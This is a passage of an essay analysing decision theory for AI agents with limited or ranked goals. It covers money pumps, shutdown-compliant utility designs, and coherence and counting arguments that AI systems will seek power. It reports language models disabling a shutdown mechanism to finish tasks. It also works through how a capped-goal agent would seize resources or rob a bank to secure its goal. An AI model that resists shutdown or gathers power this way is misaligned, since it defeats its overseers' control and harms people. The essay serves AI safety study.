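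A defender can say that the first goal matters infinitely more than the second, so no amount of wire is too much for a real improvement in the first goal's chances. Gustafsson replies that such an agent should be willing to pay any finite sum for any improvement, which seems fanatical. But he grants that infinite differences in preference may justify fanatical choices, and concludes that the argument is compelling only if the agent has no such differences that are rationally permissible.

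Lehmann gives a case in which they look reasonable. A patient will die within weeks without an operation, which leads either to a long and happy life or to death during surgery. Continuity implies that the patient should refuse if the chance of success is low enough. Lehmann doesn't object to patients who refuse, but argues that we can't call someone irrational outright for being willing to accept at any chance above zero, however small.

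Lehmann also distinguishes infinite utility from unbounded utility. A long and happy life might be infinitely better than a few weeks of life and still be the best possible outcome. Aumann objects that unbounded utilities imply some prize would justify gambling such a life away, but this doesn't apply if no prize is better than the life. A capped first goal has the same structure, since nothing is better on that goal than certain success.

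As a defence of the agent's coherence, this seems to succeed. It is no help to designers who wanted the agent to save wire.

### Treating close chances as equal

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with absolute priorities can guide choice under risk satisfactorily. An obvious way for an agent with ranked goals to attempt this is to ignore small differences on the first goal. Suppose the agent treats two chances of success as equal if they differ by less than 0.0015, and has three options.

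| Option | Chance of ten paperclips | Wire saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.997 | 3 metres |
| B | 0.998 | 2 metres |
| C | 0.999 | 1 metre |

A and B differ by only 0.001, so the agent compares them by wire and prefers A. It prefers B to C for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.002, which is too much to ignore, so it prefers C to A. These preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump applies. The agent will give up ten centimetres of wire to keep A, which it could have kept without giving up any. A smaller tolerance doesn't help, because the exploiter can use options that are closer together.

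Psychologists call this kind of ranking a lexicographic semiorder. Tversky (1969) reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that people's choices consistently and predictably form such cycles under certain experimental conditions. But Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and found no unambiguous evidence of them.

Reinforcement learning also uses tolerances. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) train systems to maximise one reward and, among the policies that do so, to maximise a second. Without some tolerance, the second reward would hardly ever count, because learned estimates are never exact. Their method measures the tolerance from the best option available, which avoids comparing options in pairs but makes the choice depend on the menu. When A, B and C are available,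 it discards A because A is 0.002 below the best, then takes B because B saves more wire than C. When only A and B are available, it takes A. Removing C changes its choice even though it hadn't chosen C, so an exploiter could alternate between the two menus and charge for each swap.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the method learns the exact ranked policy if the tolerance is smaller than every real difference between the values of two actions. They admit that this limit generally can't be known in advance. A tolerance that small prevents cycles, but any real gain on the first reward, however slight, again outranks everything else.

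With a larger tolerance, small sacrifices can add up over many steps. Skalse and colleagues show that the eventual loss on the first reward is at most

τ/(1 − γ),

where τ is the tolerance and γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, a tolerance of 0.0015 allows a total loss of up to 0.15, a hundred times as much.

### Letting a fixed chance count as enough

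In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) distinguish a tolerance, such as telling a driver to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible trip, from a fixed threshold, such as telling the driver to arrive within 30 minutes.

If the paperclip agent treats any chance of at least 99.5% as good enough, the cycle disappears. A, B and C all meet that threshold, so the agent ranks them by how much wire they save and chooses A. It also stops making spares at twelve, because eleven are enough only 99.48% of the time.

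Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, uses this design for a simulated car merging onto a highway, with rules about collisions, braking by the car behind, headway and comfort. Each rule has a limit on acceptable risk, and the method compares policies by how far they exceed it:

excess = max(risk − limit, 0).

Two policies within the limit tie on that rule, so the next rule determines which is preferred. Wongpiromsarn notes that the resulting preferences can't form a cycle.

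But a threshold on a probability breaks Independence. Suppose option D offers a 99.5% chance of ten paperclips and saves three metres of wire, while option E is certain to produce ten paperclips and saves one metre. Both meet the threshold, so the second goal decides and the agent prefers D. Now suppose a coin toss determines whether the agent gets its chosen option or nothing. The chances of ten paperclips fall to 49.75% for D and 50% for E. Neither meets the threshold, so the first goal decides and the agent prefers E. This reversal is the most exploitable way to break Independence, and Gustafsson's money pump for the weak version of Independence applies.

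Suppose the agent holds the toss for E, and the exploiter announces that if the agent wins the toss, it may swap E for D. The agent knows that it would swap, which would lower its present chance of success from 50% to 49.75%. So before the toss it pays the exploiter to cancel the offer, although it could have kept the toss without paying by refusing to swap. Since the first goal has absolute priority below the threshold, the agent would give up all its wire to cancel the offer. Unlike the two pumps against Continuity, this one inflicts a sure loss.

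An agent avoids the money pump if it applies the threshold once, to a whole policy, and then carries that policy out. Wongpiromsarn's method compares whole policies, so the car avoids the pump as long as it doesn't reconsider partway through.

Learning algorithms that work step by step have more trouble. They usually rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates a situation's value from the best values of the situations that can follow it. Tercan and Prabhu point out that this equation fails when goals have thresholds, and report that the algorithms perform very poorly in most cases. Their own method adjusts the whole policy instead. By contrast, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that strict ranking without thresholds keeps the convenient properties of ordinary reinforcement learning. Under a mild condition, some fixed policy that never randomises is best from every starting point. They attribute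 this to Independence, which strict ranking satisfies.

In the design that Tercan and Prabhu study, every goal has a threshold except the last, which is open-ended. An agent whose second goal is to make as many staples as possible would secure its ten paperclips and then turn the rest of the wire into staples, because the cap limits only what it does for its first goal.

### Weighing the goals instead

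The sum U = s + 0.01k, with s for success and k between 0 and 1 for the second concern, satisfies all four axioms. Suppose the wire is enough for a hundred paperclips and k is the fraction left over. Each paperclip then lowers the 0.01k term by 0.0001. The thirteenth raises the chance of success by about 0.0002, so the agent makes it. The fourteenth would raise that chance by less than 0.00001, so the agent stops at thirteen and keeps 87% of its wire.

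In exchange, the agent gives up absolute priority, and its designers have to decide how much wire a given chance is worth. For the options A, B and C, let k be the wire saved divided by three metres. The agent ranks A first if the weight on k is above 0.003 and C first if it is below, and neither ranking contains a cycle.

The trade is harder to accept if the first goal is safety. Shakerinava and colleagues give the example of choosing a route to a target past a dangerous area. If danger carries a penalty, the best route takes a shorter path through part of the area, but if safety is ranked first, the best route goes all the way round.

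A weighted sum can still guarantee priority if the first goal never changes by only a little. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines five utilities for an AI assistant that people must be able to correct or switch off. They cover deference to people, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact and usefulness at the task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights. For deference, the assistant scores +1 if it waits for a person's decision and −1 if it acts alone or shuts itself down. One of the conditions on the weights is

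2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅,

where α₁, α₃, α₄ and α₅ are the weights on deference, truthfulness, low impact and the task, and task utility lies between −B and B. The two points lost by not waiting then outweigh anything the assistant could gain on those other scores.

This works because the assistant's own action settles whether it has deferred, so it never has to compare a 99.98% chance of deferring with a 99.99% chance. The approach also requires task utility to be bounded by B, since otherwise no finite weight would be large enough. Nayebi proves that if the assistant has learned the utilities imperfectly, its probability of failing is at most proportional to the error, and that this limit is lower when the gap between the two sides of such conditions is wider.

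### Putting the off switch first

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that a weighted sum isn't enough. "Non-Archimedean" means that some differences in utility are infinitely larger than others, as with ranked goals. They want a robot that never blocks a shutdown its user has ordered, never causes one the user hasn't ordered, and has preferences about its tasks that don't depend on the shutdown command. They cite an experiment in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

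The paper first shows that if preferences about tasks and about shutdown are independent, the robot's utility is the sum of one term for tasks and one for shutdown. The robot then obeys an order to shut down if the bonus for complying is larger than anything it could gain from its task. But the bonus may be too small when there are several tasks. Suppose each task is worth up to 10 and the bonus is 25. With two tasks left, the robot could gain at most 20 by disobeying, so it shuts down. With three left, it could gain up to 30, so it may disobey.

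An infinite bonus would fix this, but the robot could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one, because infinity plus 5 is no larger than infinity plus 3. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank compliance first and task utility second, so the robot can still choose the compliant option that is best for its tasks.

The argument depends on task utility growing without limit as tasks accumulate. If the total is capped at 100, for example, a bonus of 101 is enough for any number of tasks, and the robot also satisfies Continuity. So "requires" in the title is too strong for robots with limited goals. However, a finite bonus lets the robot accept a tiny chance of failing to comply in exchange for more task utility, whereas ranked utilities rule out that trade.

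Ruling out all such trades has its own drawback. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive out for a coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think the shutdown command is easier to handle because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, just as a qualified pilot can take over when the autopilot switches off. But even a clear command can fail to reach the robot. If a robot put the probability of complying above everything else, it could always raise that probability a little by checking once more whether anyone had sent the command, and might never start on its tasks. Benavoli and colleagues leave how to implement ranked utilities to future work.

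## From coherence to wanting more power

The fear that a robot would block its own off switch is part of a broader argument that almost any capable AI system will protect itself and gather resources, whatever its designers asked for. Several versions of this argument start from coherence. If coherence did lead to wanting ever more resources, there would be little point in giving an AI system a limited goal.

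### Five steps from losses to resources

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of this argument. In the abstract posted in Self-Aware Systems' *Paper on the basic AI drives* (2007), he argues that systems with goals will want to improve themselves. Self-improving systems, he says, will express their goals as utility functions and try to act as rational economic agents, and will then want to protect themselves and acquire resources.

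Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009) explains the role of a utility function using a system that plays both chess and checkers. The system has to decide how to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function can record the weights. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a chess robot will try to get more computing power and money, because it needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors.

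Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the part about avoidable losses, under the slogan that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. *There are no coherence theorems* collects similar statements, including the claim that any system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser or throws away resources. Katja Grace explains why this might matter in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay for AI Impacts. An AI system that pursues its goals very competently will probably do so better than people can, so any mismatch between its goals and ours is a serious risk.

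Together, these writers suggest an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. A capable AI system will avoid losing things it values for nothing.
2. An agent that avoids all such losses obeys the four axioms.
3. An agent that obeys the axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. An expected-utility maximiser always has a use for more resources.
5. So a capable AI system will try to gain ever more resources, even at people's expense.

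Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the third premise. The other three are open to dispute, and only the fourth would rule out limited goals.

### Would a capable system avoid exploitation?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines the argument that AI systems will avoid exploitable losses and will therefore maximise expected utility. The case for the first premise is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and that an exploitable system is less competent.

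Bales rejects the second premise because no known money pump inflicts a sure loss on agents that violate Continuity. Such an agent may, like the one that saves wire, pay a fixed price for an ever smaller improvement in its chances. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and doubts that advanced systems would necessarily avoid it. He is more sympathetic than Thornley to the argument for Completeness. He also suggests that asking what goals an AI system is likely to develop may sometimes be more useful than looking for a formal model of how it decides.

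Even a system that could be exploited might not become more coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists conditions under which the threat of loss would make an agent more coherent. The agent has to notice the inconsistency, which may be hard if it arises from a combination of many preferences. The likely loss has to be large enough to be worth preventing. The agent also has to be able to change its preferences and see the loss as a reason to do so. It might instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since it approved of every trade. Grace thinks there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

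She also considers what an agent would be like after such a change. Suppose it is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. It is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop an unrelated wish, such as to ride a dolphin. By the same reasoning, an agent that inconsistently wants about ten paperclips should end up consistently wanting about ten. Armstrong's threshold agent is different, because becoming a maximiser would remove its limit.

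An agent whose utility function is a step function or has a ceiling already obeys all four axioms, so the first three premises give it no reason to change.

### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that maximising expected utility, on its own, implies almost nothing about behaviour. For example, a creature that lies on the ground twitching maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it performs and 0 to every other possible history. Yet nobody would say the creature was pursuing a goal or gathering resources.

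The same method can make the professor with cyclic preferences coherent. If the professor values the history in which they pay the dean for each swap, they lose nothing they wanted to keep.

The usual reply is that the argument concerns preferences over states of the world, such as who has which contract and how much money, not over the histories that lead to them. On that reading, someone who pays to get back to the same contract is worse off. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* agrees that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) largely agrees with Shah but finds the issue more complicated, and its author later lost confidence in the definitions it uses.

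The reply does give the argument some content. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem works for any set of outcomes, whether they are states or whole histories, so a preference for states is an extra assumption. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* points out that a utility function need not be about the resources an agent owns, and can also depend on the actions it takes. The way developers train AI systems might support the assumption. If they reward results, training will tend to remove pointless detours, and a system that valued its own twitching would score badly. But that is evidence about training and doesn't follow from the axioms.

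More importantly for limited goals, the step-utility agent has preferences over states of the world, because whether it has at least ten paperclips is a fact about the world at one moment. Restricting the argument to preferences over states therefore excludes the twitching creature but not the step-utility agent.

### The missing premise

The fourth premise is non-satiation in resources. Let V*(r) be the highest expected utility an agent can achieve with r units of resources. If the agent can leave spare resources unused, V* never falls as r increases. But the premise requires V* to keep rising, no matter how large r is.

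No coherence axiom implies that an agent wants more power. If an agent always knew what its actions would lead to, it would face no gambles, and coherence would require little more than a ranking of outcomes. That ranking could put ten paperclips at the top, tied with every larger number. If the agent is certain of having its ten, V*, the highest expected utility it can achieve, is already at its maximum of 1, so more resources would not raise it.

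Some goals even favour having less. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Such a goal is unusual, but the axioms allow it.

Three claims are easy to confuse here.

- **Coherence implies maximising.** This is a theorem if coherence means obeying all four axioms. It is doubtful if coherence means only avoiding certain losses.
- **Maximising implies unbounded wants.** This is false, because the function an agent maximises can have a ceiling and can level off completely.
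- **Bounded wants imply modest behaviour.** This is also false. An agent can want only ten paperclips and still take everything within reach to make sure of them.

The last claim is tempting for anyone who has just seen the argument from coherence fail, but it overlooks uncertainty.

### From 99.9% to 99.99%

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an AI system whose goal was to prove a single mathematical conjecture. In the version retold in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), the system turns the whole Earth into computing resources to maximise its chance of success. Its goal is all-or-nothing, so a second proof would have no value to it. But it still takes every resource, because leaving any for people would lower the probability of finding the first proof.

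The step-utility agent can behave in the same way. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of ending up with ten paperclips, and could raise this to 99.99% by taking more resources, perhaps to build spare machines or guard the ones it has. Taking the resources raises its expected utility by 0.0009. If its utility function doesn't penalize taking them, it will do so regardless of how many there are or who was using them.

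Now suppose the agent's designers subtract c from its utility when it takes the resources. It compares 0.9999 − c with 0.999, so it takes them if c is less than 0.0009, is indifferent if c is exactly 0.0009, and leaves them if c is higher. Like any small second concern within the same utility function, this penalty doesn't expose the agent to money pumps.

A cost well below 0.0009 can also stop the agent eventually. Suppose each further batch of resources costs 0.00005 and cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was.

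| Chance of success | With another batch | Gain before cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.0009 | 0.00085 |
| 99.99% | 99.999% | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| 99.999% | 99.9999% | 0.000009 | −0.000041 |

The agent takes two batches and stops. Without the cost, it would continue for as long as another batch made any difference.

It stops this soon because each batch is so effective. Suppose instead that it needs ten times its present resources to cut the risk to a tenth, a hundred times to cut it to a hundredth, and so on. If it holds r times its present resources, and each multiple costs k, its expected utility is

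1 − 0.001/r − kr,

which is highest when r = √(0.001/k). With k at one billionth, the agent wants 1,000 times what it has now. With k at a millionth of that, it wants a million times as much. The goal is the same in both cases, so how much the agent takes depends on the cost its designers chose and on how quickly extra resources reduce the risk.

The penalty must also cover what the designers want to protect. If it applies only to resources the agent holds itself, the agent could have a helper hold them instead.

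These examples assume that taking more is safe. Suppose that an attempt to seize resources fails with probability q, and that failure leaves the agent with no paperclips. Ignoring any other cost, it makes the attempt only if

(1 − q) × 0.9999 > 0.999,

so q has to be below about 0.09%. An agent with only a 10% chance of getting its ten paperclips otherwise would accept a failure risk of almost 90%. A paperclip maximiser that could use the resources to make a million paperclips would accept a 99.99% risk of failure, even if it already had a 99.9% chance of ten, because its average would still rise to 100.

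A ceiling can therefore make an agent much less willing to take risks for power, particularly when it expects to succeed without more power. But a ceiling gives no protection when the agent can gain power without risk or sacrifice. An AI system may have more such opportunities as it becomes more capable.

### What most goals favour

Certainty-chasing explains why one particular agent might seek power. Theorems on power-seeking instead concern how many possible goals would lead an agent to seek it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends earlier results for maximisers to several other kinds of agent, including satisficers and quantilizers.

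Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser takes the best outcome, while a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the two outcomes above it. For comparison, a minimiser takes the worst.

| Agent | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
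|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2 of 6 |
| Satisficer | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Minimiser | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2 of 6 |

According to a caption in the paper, two thirds of assignments favour survival for every kind of agent in the table. But by the paper's own figures, only one third favour survival for the satisficer, and the rest are ties. The theorem still holds, because no assignment makes the satisficer more likely to die than to survive.

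In general, let A and B be finite sets of options, where B contains n copies of A. A copy is made by swapping the labels of some outcomes, such as death and the cherry, in a way that leaves the agent's full set of options unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, among all the ways of rearranging a utility function's values, at least n times as many make the agent more likely to choose from B as make it more likely to choose from A. Staying alive usually keeps more outcomes available than dying does, so most rearrangements favour staying alive.

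This result holds whether or not utility has a ceiling. But the theorem depends more on the number of options than on any desire for power. Averaged over the six assignments, every agent in the table survives two thirds of the time, the same rate as choosing among the three outcomes at random.

The result also depends on its assumptions about non-maximisers. Its satisficer is equally likely to pick any acceptable option, so the result doesn't apply to a satisficer that takes the first acceptable option or the one that requires least effort. Its quantilizer draws from a reference distribution in which every option is equally likely, so it lacks the protection of a distribution based on human behaviour, in which attempts to seize power are rare.

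Turner and Tadepalli add that their results needn't be worrying if an AI system shares human interests, or if changing its goal can't redirect it towards other outcomes. But they speculate that better training methods will make systems easier to redirect. For example, an older learning algorithm never got out of the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward could make it seek anything beyond that room. An algorithm that explores better can leave if the reward is elsewhere.

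### When power predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. This definition doesn't rely on a particular kind of environment. Tarsney assumes a finite number of outcomes and scales every utility function to run from 0 to 1, so the results apply to bounded goals.

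Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome over another, and the agent almost certainly cares about some difference between outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

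This second result can apply to the step-utility agent when it has a 99.9% chance of success, but not when it is already certain of success, because a zero chance of failure is the lowest possible. Uncertainty has the same role here as in the paperclip example.

Real options are rarely so easy to rank. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, and each of the other nine has a probability of 1/12.

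| Step-utility agent | Chance of success if it rules one out | Chance of success if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten outcomes satisfy it | 100% | 91.7% |
| One of the ten outcomes satisfies it | 11.1% | 25% |

Both agents have all-or-nothing goals, but they want different kinds of power. The easily satisfied agent wants protection against its single bad outcome, while the other wants help reaching its single good one. We can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing how demanding its goal is.

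The prediction is clearer when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an expected-utility maximiser, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most of these agents unless they have very good prospects without it or seeking it has very large downsides. A step-utility agent at 99.9% has very good prospects, so even a small downside may deter it.

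The results predict much less in a world with many competing agents, none of which can expect to get close to absolute power. An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. And one agent's power does not always come at another's expense. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping that one of them proposed, each has absolute power over the order. The results also assume that AI systems are expected-utility maximisers, and Tarsney doubts the argument that optimisation will make them so.

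### Who would rob the bank?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of this establishes a risk of catastrophe. Power might make many goals easier to achieve even if not many agents pursue it. Many agents might also pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad writes that he would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

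His objections to the theorems focus on a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, which the later work extends. That paper's results concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They might help to show that an AI already intent on disempowering people would resist being switched off, but not why it would have that intention.

Thorstad also argues that the counting argument seems to prove too much. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the agent would choose to enter it under most rearrangements of its values. Either this gives designers an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

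Another objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime. Those rearrangements don't make him any more likely to commit a crime. This is a good reply to anyone who reads "most rearrangements" as "most AI systems", since developers don't assign rewards at random, but it doesn't show that the goals training produces will be safe.

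Thorstad's evidence on that question is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it said no. Such an answer is weak evidence of how a model would act as an agent, and the shutdown experiment that Benavoli and colleagues cite supports the opposite conclusion.

His bank example also depends on his caring about several things at once. An agent that wants only its ten paperclips doesn't care about people, so it would rob the bank if the money improved its chance of success even slightly more than the risks of the robbery reduced it.
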